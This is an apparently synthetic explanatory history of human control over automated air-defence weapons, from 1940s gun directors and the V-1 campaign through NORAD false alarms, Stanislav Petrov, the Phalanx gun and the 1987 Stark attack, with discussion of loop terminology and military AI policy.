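# Operational Tempo and Human Control in Automated Weapon Systems, from 1940s Air Defence to Military AI

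## What it means for a weapon to act faster than a person

Operational tempo is the rate at which a force detects, decides and acts, relative to its opponent. In air defence, seconds matter because the defender has only until the aircraft or missile arrives. From the 1940s onward, armed forces therefore gave machines more and more of the work of detecting, tracking and shooting at aircraft and missiles. Such systems are now common. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, reports that at least 89 militaries use them.

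Most public argument about automated weapons concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but a weapon does not need AI to pick out a target and fire on it without waiting for a person. To understand what AI changes, it helps to know first what a machine does in an attack and how long a person would take to do the same work.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from selecting the target to the end of firing. The full sequence, including the work before the engagement and the check after it, has six steps. The table shows these steps for a warship with an object flying towards it.

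| Step | What has to happen | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that something is there | Pick the object out of the radar or infrared signal |
| Track | Follow the object | Compute its speed, heading and height |
| Identify | Judge whether it is a missile, a friendly aircraft or an airliner | Compare it with stored conditions or learned patterns |
| Decide | Choose whether to attack it | Recommend an attack, or start one when the conditions hold |
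| Fire | Aim, shoot and guide the weapon | All of it |
| Assess | Judge whether the threat is gone | Check whether the track has vanished, and shoot again if not |

Designers can automate any of these steps and leave the next one to a person. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, allows a weapon to automate many of them without counting as autonomous. The machine may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator still chooses what to attack. That choice depends heavily on the identification before it. When a contact is already marked as hostile, the operator only agrees or disagrees with that label, often with no time to check the grounds for it.

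The machine that chooses targets does not have to be inside the weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software should itself count as an autonomous weapon if it combines sensor feeds, selects targets and sends drones against them without an operator.

### Reaction time, decision time and the time budget

Reaction time is the fraction of a second a person needs to respond to an expected signal. The textbook figure for pressing a key when a light comes on is about a quarter of a second, and it grows when the person has to choose between several keys. Decision time is the time a person needs to judge what a contact is and whether to fire on it. It ranges from seconds to minutes, with no standard figure, because it depends on the evidence. For example, if an aircraft does not answer a radio call, the operator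 may need time to call again.

How much of this a defender can afford depends on the time budget, the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response can still work. For a missile flying straight at a ship, a rough version is

$B = (R - r)/v - f$

where *R* is the distance at which the ship detects the missile, *r* the closest distance at which destroying it still protects the ship, *v* the missile's speed, and *f* the time the defending weapon needs to aim and reach it. Take some invented numbers: detection at 15 km, a closest distance of 1 km, and 10 seconds for aiming and flight. A missile at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, leaves a budget of about 37 seconds. At 900 metres per second the budget is under 6 seconds. The missile is three times as fast and the budget less than a sixth as long, because the ten seconds for aiming and flight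 have not shrunk. At 1,700 metres per second, roughly where "hypersonic" begins, the missile covers the 14 km in just over 8 seconds and the budget is negative. No decision is quick enough at that point, whether a person or a machine makes it, and the ship needs a longer-ranged radar or a faster weapon. Several slower missiles arriving together squeeze the operator too, since one person has to divide the same 37 seconds among them.

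So when someone describes a weapon as "faster than human reaction", the phrase can mean three things.

Acting faster than a person may mean only that the weapon carries out an attack faster. A person has chosen the target, and the machine aims and fires more quickly than a person could by hand, so nobody loses any say over the attack.

Acting faster than a person may mean deciding faster. Suppose a program classifies a contact and decides to fire in a tenth of a second, while an operator would need 30 seconds. If 37 seconds are available, the operator can still take the full 30, because the machine can show its answer and wait. Designers and commanders choose whether it waits.

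Or it may mean that the machine leaves no time for a veto. Whether it does depends on whether one counts only the time an operator needs to press a stop button or also the time needed to decide. An operator with three seconds can certainly press the button, but if it takes thirty seconds to find out whether the contact is an airliner, the operator can only guess, or follow a habit of always or never pressing. Bode and Watts mean something close to this when they call human control "meaningless" in some air defence systems, because the speed of the system and the complexity of its tasks leave people unable to exercise "deliberative control".

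### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it fires by itself and nobody can stop it.

If the person does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop holds its fire, and the missile may hit the ship, whereas a weapon with a human on the loop shoots, perhaps at something that no person has judged. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, describe a similar contrast as "management by consent" against "management by exception". They prefer consent because it keeps the operator engaged, but they exempt situations where the time available is close to zero, which are the ones that push armed forces towards automatic fire.

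The US Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The department's directive gives no time in seconds for this intervention, so a weapon can count as operator-supervised because an operator can veto its engagements, even if no one has established how long a veto takes. It also seems possible to read the damage clause as satisfied when the operator is too late to stop the first shot but in time to prevent the tenth.

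The two vocabularies roughly match. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. It also describes a drone that shows how loose the match can be. The Altius, made by the US arms company Anduril, can find and track targets by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, a person still makes the final decision on each attack. The Altius is therefore used as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could perhaps run as an autonomous one if procedures changed.

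In the other case, which is hypothetical, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier. The formation seems to qualify as a "specific target group" under the directive, but it has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones now search the area for single tanks, the definition does not settle whether the operator has still selected them. The problem arises only because time has passed since the operator made the choice.

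Sources disagree on whether anyone already fights with humans out of the loop. Just Security points to the V2U, a Russian attack drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can choose and strike targets without a radio link. CSIS says Russia is closest to full autonomy on board a drone, but that no one has fielded it.

Officials do not always use these terms carefully. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's provisions never use the word "loop", and they set rules for weapons that need no operator after activation. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage a move from systems with a human in the loop to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon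 Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Diplomats and campaigners need a standard as well as a description, but they have not agreed on one. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums lack even a shared definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Before its review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for negotiations on binding rules. The conference agreed only to continue work for another two years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

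Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the civil society organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Forty-two states backed it in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army publication. Bode and Watts divide it into three parts: the technology, the conditions of use, and the interaction between person and machine. They argue that for this interaction to be meaningful, operators must have the means to abort, and must also understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice.

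The United States requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It has deliberately left "appropriate" undefined. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement that the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. NATO's principles use similar wording, "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a British defence publication calls for "appropriate human oversight".

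Critics of the US phrase can fairly object that a standard which varies with every circumstance is hard to fail. But the campaigners' word "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, add that the campaigners' phrase implies a person micromanaging a machine with little autonomy. They also note that the expert group working under the UN convention has moved to a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

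The difference in wording reflects a disagreement about when a person must exercise judgment. If a gun fires two seconds after detection, a commander who thought carefully before switching it on may well have exercised appropriate judgment, but it is much harder to see how anyone has control, in Bode and Watts's sense, over the particular shot.

### Control exercised beforehand

People can limit a weapon before it detects anything by setting the rules for what counts as a target, the area and hours in which the weapon may fire, and the mode it runs in, from manual to fully automatic. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. Some homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch count as semi-autonomous because crews rely on tactics to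 make it likely that only the selected targets are in front of the seeker when it switches on.

Hepworth and colleagues see this as normal military practice. Under the Western doctrine of mission command, a commander states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to do the rest. They would extend a version of this doctrine to machines, and they speak of "command" where others speak of control. Bode and Watts disagree. They accept that technical limits and conditions of use matter, but they regard what the operator can do at the moment of use as decisive.

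The objection to relying on control in advance is strongest where the surroundings change. A commander who puts a gun on automatic for an hour over an empty sea has made a real judgment about the conditions. If a rescue helicopter arrives after forty minutes, that judgment no longer applies, and someone has to notice in time. Control in advance may be enough where the area stays closed to everyone else.

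### Written rules and learned patterns

Rules set beforehand are easiest to check in a rule-based system, which acts on conditions written by its designers or operators. For example, the system might fire on anything below 100 metres that approaches the ship faster than 250 metres per second. Anyone who reads that rule can work out what the system will do with a given track. The weapon can still be unsafe or unpredictable in the field, even if the rule is sound, because the radar may measure the height wrongly and the weapon may then fire at something the rule excludes.

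A learned system gets its conditions from data. Engineers show a program many labelled images or signals and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for what a tank looks like. Testers can try thousands of cases, but they cannot work out from the program how it will answer a case they have not tried, and retraining may change answers that were right. This is the main reason Anews cautions that AI may make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

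Whether a weapon system uses machine learning does not determine whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The US definition depends on what the weapon does without an operator and does not mention learning. When the directive came out, a Pentagon official told Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that not all autonomous weapons would use AI. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself, arguably met the definition in the early 1990s.

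A person who has time to object may still fail to because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Experiments have measured this effect. Cowen and Williams link it to long quiet periods, monotony and fatigue, conditions found on many watches at sea.

Two questions apply to the weapons and accidents in the rest of this history. The first is whether machines were already deciding and firing faster than a person could decide before modern AI. The second is whether a weapon's approval covers its foreseeable use. A weapons review, the legal examination before a weapon enters service, considers particular missions, places, targets, modes and software, and Directive 3000.09 requires new approval for some later changes. Crews may still use the weapon in other places, in other modes or against other targets, in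 ways that a reasonable reviewer could have expected from the start.

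## Gun directors, SAGE and missile-warning computers, 1940 to 1983

Air defenders first used machines to do arithmetic. An anti-aircraft shell takes several seconds to reach its target, so the crew has to aim at where the aircraft will be by then. Crews in 1940 already had mechanical calculators for this, but several people had to follow the aircraft through telescopes and keep pointers matched on dials, while others turned the gun and set the fuze. By the summer of 1944, the best-equipped batteries could aim without anyone doing arithmetic.

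### Aiming at a flying bomb

Those batteries combined an American radar, the SCR-584, with an electrical computer called a gun director, power-driven guns, and shells with proximity fuzes. An engagement ran like this:

1. An operator found the target's echo and switched the radar to automatic tracking. The beam circled slightly off the centre line of the dish. If the echo came back stronger on one side of the circle, the target had drifted that way, and motors turned the dish to follow it.
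2. The radar sent the target's bearing, its angle above the horizon and its altitude to the director, as FortWiki's *SCR-584* describes.
3. The director represented the target's position as voltages and worked out its velocity from how fast they changed. It then solved $P_f = P + v\,t(P_f)$, where *P* is the target's present position, *v* its velocity, and $t(P_f)$ the time a shell needs to reach the future position $P_f$. The unknown is on both sides because the flight time depends on where the shell is going, so a feedback circuit adjusted the two until they agreed.
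4. The director corrected for wind and for the gun's ballistics and sent the result to the guns, whose motors turned them to match.
5. The crew loaded and fired. A small radio set in the nose of each shell sent out a signal and detonated the shell when the reflection showed that something was close. With the older fuzes, the crew had to set the expected range before firing.

If a target is flying at 600 km/h and a shell takes eight seconds to reach it, the gun must aim about 1.3 km ahead. This works only if the target keeps flying straight while the shell is in the air. A bomber pilot could make the shell miss by turning, but the V-1, the pilotless jet-powered bomb that Germany launched at London from June 1944, took no evasive action.

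Even so, the guns did badly at first. Alexander reports in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'* that before mid-July they destroyed less than ten per cent of the V-1s they engaged. Planners had put the guns inland on the Kent Downs to protect their radars from jamming. Intelligence had predicted approaches at up to 6,000 feet, but the bombs came in at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, too low for crews to swing the mobile heavy guns onto them by hand, and trees and buildings blocked the view. Fighters chasing bombs into the gun belt also restricted the gunners' fire.

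On 13 July Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, ordered almost 1,000 guns to the coast. The new belt ran from 10,000 yards out at sea to 5,000 yards inland, and fighters had to stay above 5,000 feet when they crossed it. At 600 km/h a V-1 crossed the whole belt in about 80 seconds. Alexander's figures for the weeks before and after the move are:

| | 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 15 July to 5 September 1944 |
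|---|---|---|
| V-1s observed by the defences | 2,934 | 3,791 |
| Destroyed by guns | 261 | 1,198 |
| Destroyed by fighters | 924 | 847 |
| Reached London | 1,270 | 1,070 |

In successive weeks after the move, the guns destroyed 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and 74 per cent of the V-1s they engaged. The National Interest's *Cruise Missile Defense 101* reports that the number of shells fired for each V-1 shot down fell from about 2,500 to 100 by August, but it gives an early success rate of one bomb in six, which is higher than Alexander's figure.

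It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from automation, because the clear field of fire, the new radars, the power-driven guns and the new fuzes arrived at about the same time. By one estimate, the proximity fuze alone was seven times as lethal against V-1s as its predecessor. The guns moved once, but their results kept improving for seven weeks afterwards, which suggests that new equipment and practice contributed more than the new position.

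The gunners still chose which echo to follow and when to fire, but Hill had already settled most of the identification by ordering friendly aircraft to keep clear of the belt. A low, fast object inside it was almost certainly a flying bomb. Exercising control in advance worked because Hill could clear the airspace. It did not protect everybody on the ground, since malfunctioning proximity fuzes sometimes shredded the tents of gunners camped in front of the heavy guns.

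### SAGE and Bomarc

The gun director dealt with one target at a time. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the United States built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) to watch a whole continent for bombers. Its first direction centre opened in New Jersey in 1958. Each centre was a windowless concrete building with two vacuum-tube computers, one of them on standby.

Distant radars sent their detections to the centre over telephone lines. The computer joined successive detections into tracks, calculated speed and heading, and drew the result on dozens of screens. Operators used a light-sensitive "gun" to point at tracks the computer had lost or confused and correct them. Other operators compared the tracks with the flight plans airlines had filed. When a track matched no plan, an officer decided whether to call it unknown and whether to send a fighter to look.

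The officer also chose the weapon. The computer then calculated an intercept course and updated it as the target moved. It could radio steering commands to the autopilot of some interceptors, including the F-106, so the pilot kept hands off the controls for much of the flight. Near the target, the pilot could still look at the aircraft ahead and hold fire. Soviet practice was similar. ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, describes fighters that ground controllers could fly by datalink, leaving the pilot very little to do.

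Bomarc, in service from 1959, was a winged missile the size of a small fighter, and many carried nuclear warheads. A booster lifted it vertically, ramjet engines drove it towards the target, and SAGE steered it by radio until its own radar found the bomber and took over for the final dive. A person ordered the launch, but the missile had no pilot to check what the target was.

SAGE operators had far more time than the gunners of 1944. A bomber at 900 km/h needs about 23 minutes to cover 350 km, enough for an officer to send a fighter to identify it. The designers automated mainly because the number of aircraft would have overwhelmed people plotting by hand, and much less because any single aircraft was too fast to judge. The mass bomber raid they planned for never came. Operators spent 25 years mostly distinguishing airliners from stray aircraft, while the ballistic missile, which SAGE could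 not stop, became the main threat.

### Ranking threats at sea

The US Navy had the same problem in the smaller space of a ship's operations room, where sailors marked aircraft by hand on transparent boards and fell behind when many arrived at once. The Naval Tactical Data System, which went to sea in the early 1960s, used digital computers for this work. At first, operators still had to mark each new radar echo on a screen. The computer then projected its track forward between radar sweeps and sent it by radio to other ships.

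It also ranked the threats and suggested a weapon for each. The simplest ranking of this kind divides each aircraft's distance by its speed. An aircraft 60 km away at 300 metres per second arrives in 200 seconds, and one 45 km away at 150 metres per second arrives in 300, so the more distant aircraft ranks first. Officers accepted the suggested weapon or chose differently.

The ranking saved time, but it also influenced which contacts officers examined. With 200 seconds for the first aircraft and several more behind it, an officer had little reason to study the contact in sixth place, and the ranking gave no sign if someone had labelled that contact wrongly. The Navy had wanted the system to defend fleets against massed air attack, but off Vietnam, crews used it largely to pick out any North Vietnamese fighters following American aircraft back from raids. Its successor, Aegis, went further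 and could fire by itself.

### November 1979: test data on the live system

During the Cold War, missile-warning computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, collected data from satellites and radars. They sent the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based nuclear missiles. The computers did not fire weapons themselves. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from Soviet territory. An older system for detecting launches from submarines near the coast gave only three to seven minutes.

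On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Officers then checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the false data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way, though the Union of Concerned Scientists says it took six.

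According to the National Security Archive, engineers were testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. The Archive calls the popular explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

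NORAD should not have been testing on the live system. Its officials had seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but did not get the money. After the alarm, the Air Force installed a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO.

### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and soon afterwards 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes what followed. Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 after twelve minutes and,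 shortly afterwards, 220 that had supposedly already landed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The emergency conference ended after 32 minutes.

The fault was in a 46-cent chip. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), lists the duty officers' reasons for rejecting the warning. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and the displays at different command posts did not match. NORAD's own screens, which received data by another route, showed nothing.

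The alarm returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault. SAC crews started their engines again, and SAC called off the alert after 17 minutes.

Until then, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. A person gave the order, but the rule left as little room for judgment as an automatic switch. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the sensor data.

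Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at 3 a.m. during one of these alarms and was about to wake the president when another call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better with the hour of the call.

### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

In 1983 Soviet leaders feared a first strike. Yuri Andropov, who led the country by then, had been head of the KGB in 1981. In a speech that year, he made it the agency's main objective not to miss preparations for such a strike (National Security Archive, 2018).

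On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like rocket exhaust to the satellite's sensors. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether he thought the attack was real. Ground radars could not confirm or rule out an attack until about a quarter of an hour after launch, when any missiles would come over the horizon. Petrov reported a false alarm. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system, but he admitted he had not been certain.

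No one knows whether Petrov's doubts alone prevented a retaliatory launch, as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) claims. His job was to report, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation.

### How far the lesson reaches

The usual lesson is that people could overrule the machine because they had minutes to decide and other evidence to check. In a memo that Time reprinted in part, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to irretrievable action. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater concluded that the equipment had failed but that "the human part correctly evaluated it".

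The lesson holds up well for June 1980. The officers had sensor data that the faulty chip could not affect, and they had practice from holding 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. The steps they took in the meantime were reversible, because a crew can shut down an engine, and no missile would have been launched if they had done nothing.

It is weaker as a general rule because every alarm in the record was false. An officer who disbelieved all of them on principle would have done as well as one who weighed the evidence, and the record cannot show whether these officers would have recognised a real attack. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a true one, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have coped with an attack that began amid false data.

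Corroborating evidence was not always available either. On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The radar had detected a real object, so officers could not dismiss the warning on the grounds that no sensor showed anything. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Petrov had no data from a second sensor in time and relied on what he thought a real attack would look like.

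Critics add that the timing was lucky. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same faults could have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, points to late-1970s plans to launch while an attack was still on its way, which weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. The senators denied that the United States had come close to unleashing nuclear war, while GAO told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These statements are compatible, because bombers can take off too early without anyone being close to ordering an attack.

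None of these alarms shows that a person can overrule a weapon in an engagement lasting seconds. Even on 6 June, when the officers had seen the same error three days before, they took two minutes to convene a conference. The crew of an automatic gun such as Phalanx has far less time and may have nothing to check the gun's radar against. If the crew does nothing, the gun fires shells that cannot be recalled.

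Another, smaller alarm occurred on 28 May 1980. For six seconds SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, and a backup command centre's showed 9,000. According to Brown, the officers recognised the error immediately, and the display cleared before anyone had acted. The error did no harm because no weapon was connected to the display. An automatic gun taking its targets from that data could have opened fire within those six seconds, before the officers could stop it.

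## The Phalanx gun: automatic fire in the last seconds

On 21 October 1967, two small Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* off Port Said with Soviet-made Styx missiles, fired from beyond the reach of the destroyer's guns. Until then, navies had built their air defences mainly against aircraft. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue*, the companion to their study of human control, describe the sinking as a spur to the development of the American Phalanx gun. (They place it in the Six Day War, which had ended four months earlier.)

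The Styx flew at about 100 metres or higher, so a ship's radar could pick it up from far away. Later missiles, most famously the French Exocet, flew a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hid them from the ship's radar for most of their flight.

### How long the ship has

Radar waves travel almost straight while the sea curves away beneath them. From a height *h*, the distance to the horizon is about $\sqrt{2Rh}$, where *R* is the Earth's radius. The air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth as a third larger than it is. With the height in metres and the distance in kilometres, the result is $4.12\sqrt{h}$. The missile has a horizon too, so the two distances add up:

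$d \approx 4.12\,(\sqrt{h_a} + \sqrt{h_m})$

where $h_a$ is the height of the antenna and $h_m$ the height of the missile. An antenna at 20 metres can see a missile at 100 metres from almost 60 km away. If the missile comes in at 3 metres, the distance drops to 25.6 km. A taller mast helps less than one might hope. Doubling the antenna's height to 40 metres adds under 8 km, or 25 seconds against a missile at 300 metres per second.

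The table combines this horizon with the distances Watts and Bode give for each step Phalanx carries out. The last row uses a gun range of 2 km.

| Point in the attack | Distance from the ship | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile comes over the radar horizon | 25.6 km | 85 s | 32 s |
| Phalanx search radar picks it up | 16 km (10 miles) | 54 s | 20 s |
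| Phalanx tracking radar locks on | 8 km (5 miles) | 27 s | 10 s |
| Gun opens fire at the earliest | 3.2 km (2 miles) | 11 s | 4 s |
| Missile is inside a 2 km gun range | 2 km | 6.7 s | 2.5 s |

The two-kilometre range is a compromise between published figures. Watts and Bode list a maximum range of 5 km, while the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* gives about one mile.

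The gun cannot use all of the last 6.7 seconds, because a missile that breaks up very close to the ship may throw burning fuel and wreckage into it. If the gun has to destroy the missile at least 500 metres away, it has 5 seconds against the slower missile and 1.9 against the faster one. According to General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), the gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. It can therefore fire about 375 rounds at the slower missile and 140 at the faster one. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds, enough for four of the slower missiles.

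Although nobody can aim a gun by hand in those conditions, an officer may still have time to decide whether to fire. The slower missile takes 78 seconds to get from the radar horizon to a range of 2 km, so an officer who needs 30 seconds to judge a contact could do so twice. Against the faster missile, the same officer has just under 30 seconds. These are best cases because they assume that someone notices the missile as soon as it comes over the horizon. If the first warning is the search radar's detection at 10 miles, the officer has 43 seconds before the gun can open fire on the slower missile and 16 seconds before it can open fire on the faster one.

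### From detection to cease-fire

The US Navy tested Phalanx aboard the destroyer *Bigelow* in 1977. Production began in 1978 with orders for 23 American and 14 foreign guns, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. The aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* took the gun to sea in 1980. By 2017 the manufacturer had built about 850 for 24 countries.

General Dynamics, which makes the gun for Phalanx, advertises the system as the only such weapon in service that can autonomously do everything from searching for targets to confirming the kill. Watts and Bode's catalogue makes this hard to believe. The Dutch Goalkeeper does much the same, according to its manufacturer, and the catalogue describes the Russian AK-630M as completely automatic. The Soviet navy accepted the AK-630M in 1979, the same year the Dutch tested their first Goalkeeper prototype, so the three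 navies had evidently reached similar conclusions about automatic fire.

In automatic mode, an engagement by Phalanx runs as follows:

1. **Search.** A radar on the gun mount sweeps the area around the ship. When it finds something approaching, the software starts a track and gives it a priority.
2. **Test.** The software compares the track with set conditions. Roughly, it checks whether the object is closing on the ship, whether it could still turn to hit it, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum. The actual settings are secret.
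3. **Track.** If the object passes, a second, narrower radar locks on and measures its position and speed precisely enough to aim.
4. **Fire.** The computer works out where the object will be when the rounds arrive, much as the gun directors of 1944 did, and opens fire at the range the software has chosen.
5. **Correct.** The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target. The computer measures how far the rounds are passing from the target and shifts the aim by that amount.
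6. **Stop.** The gun fires until the missile breaks up or loses its way, then turns to the next threat or ceases fire. It keeps searching throughout.

The correction matters because Phalanx fires solid metal penetrators, without the proximity fuzes that helped the gunners of 1944, so a near miss has no effect. At 1.5 km, an aiming error of about a seventeenth of a degree puts the rounds 1.5 metres off target, and an Exocet is only about 35 cm across.

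Phalanx is a rule-based system that selects targets by how they move, not by what they are. As far as public descriptions show, it does not check an aircraft's identification signal, so a friendly aircraft flying fast and low towards the ship can meet its targeting rules as easily as a missile can.

### What the crew controls

The crew can set the gun to standby, manual or automatic mode. On standby, it does not engage targets. In manual mode, it searches and tracks but waits for an operator's order to fire. *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes an official as saying that the gun should still sound alarms in this mode. In automatic mode, it fires when its firing conditions are met. Manual mode therefore puts a human in the loop, while automatic mode puts one on the loop if somebody is watching.

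Operators also have a hold-fire control, which keeps the gun from shooting or stops it once it has started. They can limit the sectors where it may engage, and built-in stops keep it from shooting into the ship's structure. The stops create blind zones, so the captain may have to turn the ship to give the gun a clear shot.

Block 1B, a later version that went to sea in 1999, added an infrared camera so that the gun could also engage small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. According to a U.S. Navy fact file, Phalanx engages missiles and aircraft automatically but has a "man-in-the-loop" arrangement for the newer targets. In the terms of the US directive, the same gun could be an autonomous weapon against a missile and a semi-autonomous one against a speedboat. Phalanx was designed to stop missiles, but a land-based version shoots at rockets and mortar shells.

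### The *Stark*, 1987: a gun on standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles, apparently by mistake, at the American frigate *Stark*, which was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. The missiles killed 37 of the crew, and the ship did not fire a shot.

The timeline below comes mainly from the formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released under the Freedom of Information Act. The launch distance of the first missile comes from the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

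| Local time | The Mirage and its missiles | Aboard the *Stark* |
|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | Flying south over the northern Gulf | The captain tells the officer in charge of the operations room to watch it closely |
| 20:50 | Still approaching | The Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet without telling that officer |
| 21:03 | 80 km away | A petty officer asks to send a radio warning; the officer tells him to wait |
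| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 60 km | Nobody notices the turn |
| 21:07 | Fires the first Exocet at about 42 km | The officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | Fires the second Exocet | The crew sends two radio warnings and arms the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart | Phalanx is still on standby |

The captain, Glenn Brindel, gave reporters a different account a few days later. He said the crew was switching Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first missile exploded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The investigators found that the gun had been on standby throughout the attack and that nobody had even switched it to manual.

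Brindel also said that he did not normally use automatic mode because the gun might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. This was a sensible worry. The Naval Institute reports that Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day and had made 330 attack flights against shipping in the previous nine months. Brindel said the rules at the time counted them as friendly. If the gun had classified one of them as a missile and fired automatically, it would have killed a pilot from a country that the United States was quietly supporting.

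Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The Naval Institute thinks Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the *Stark* had also turned broadside. But the ship held its course, and the missiles came from near the edge of the gun's arc of fire, possibly along its blind zone. The gun had a badly connected wire, had intermittently failed one of its tests, and had not been fired for calibration since 22 March. The crew wrongly believed that they could fire it for practice only in approved gunnery areas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, the Navy's investigators nevertheless concluded that the ship's weapons could have defended it "if properly employed".

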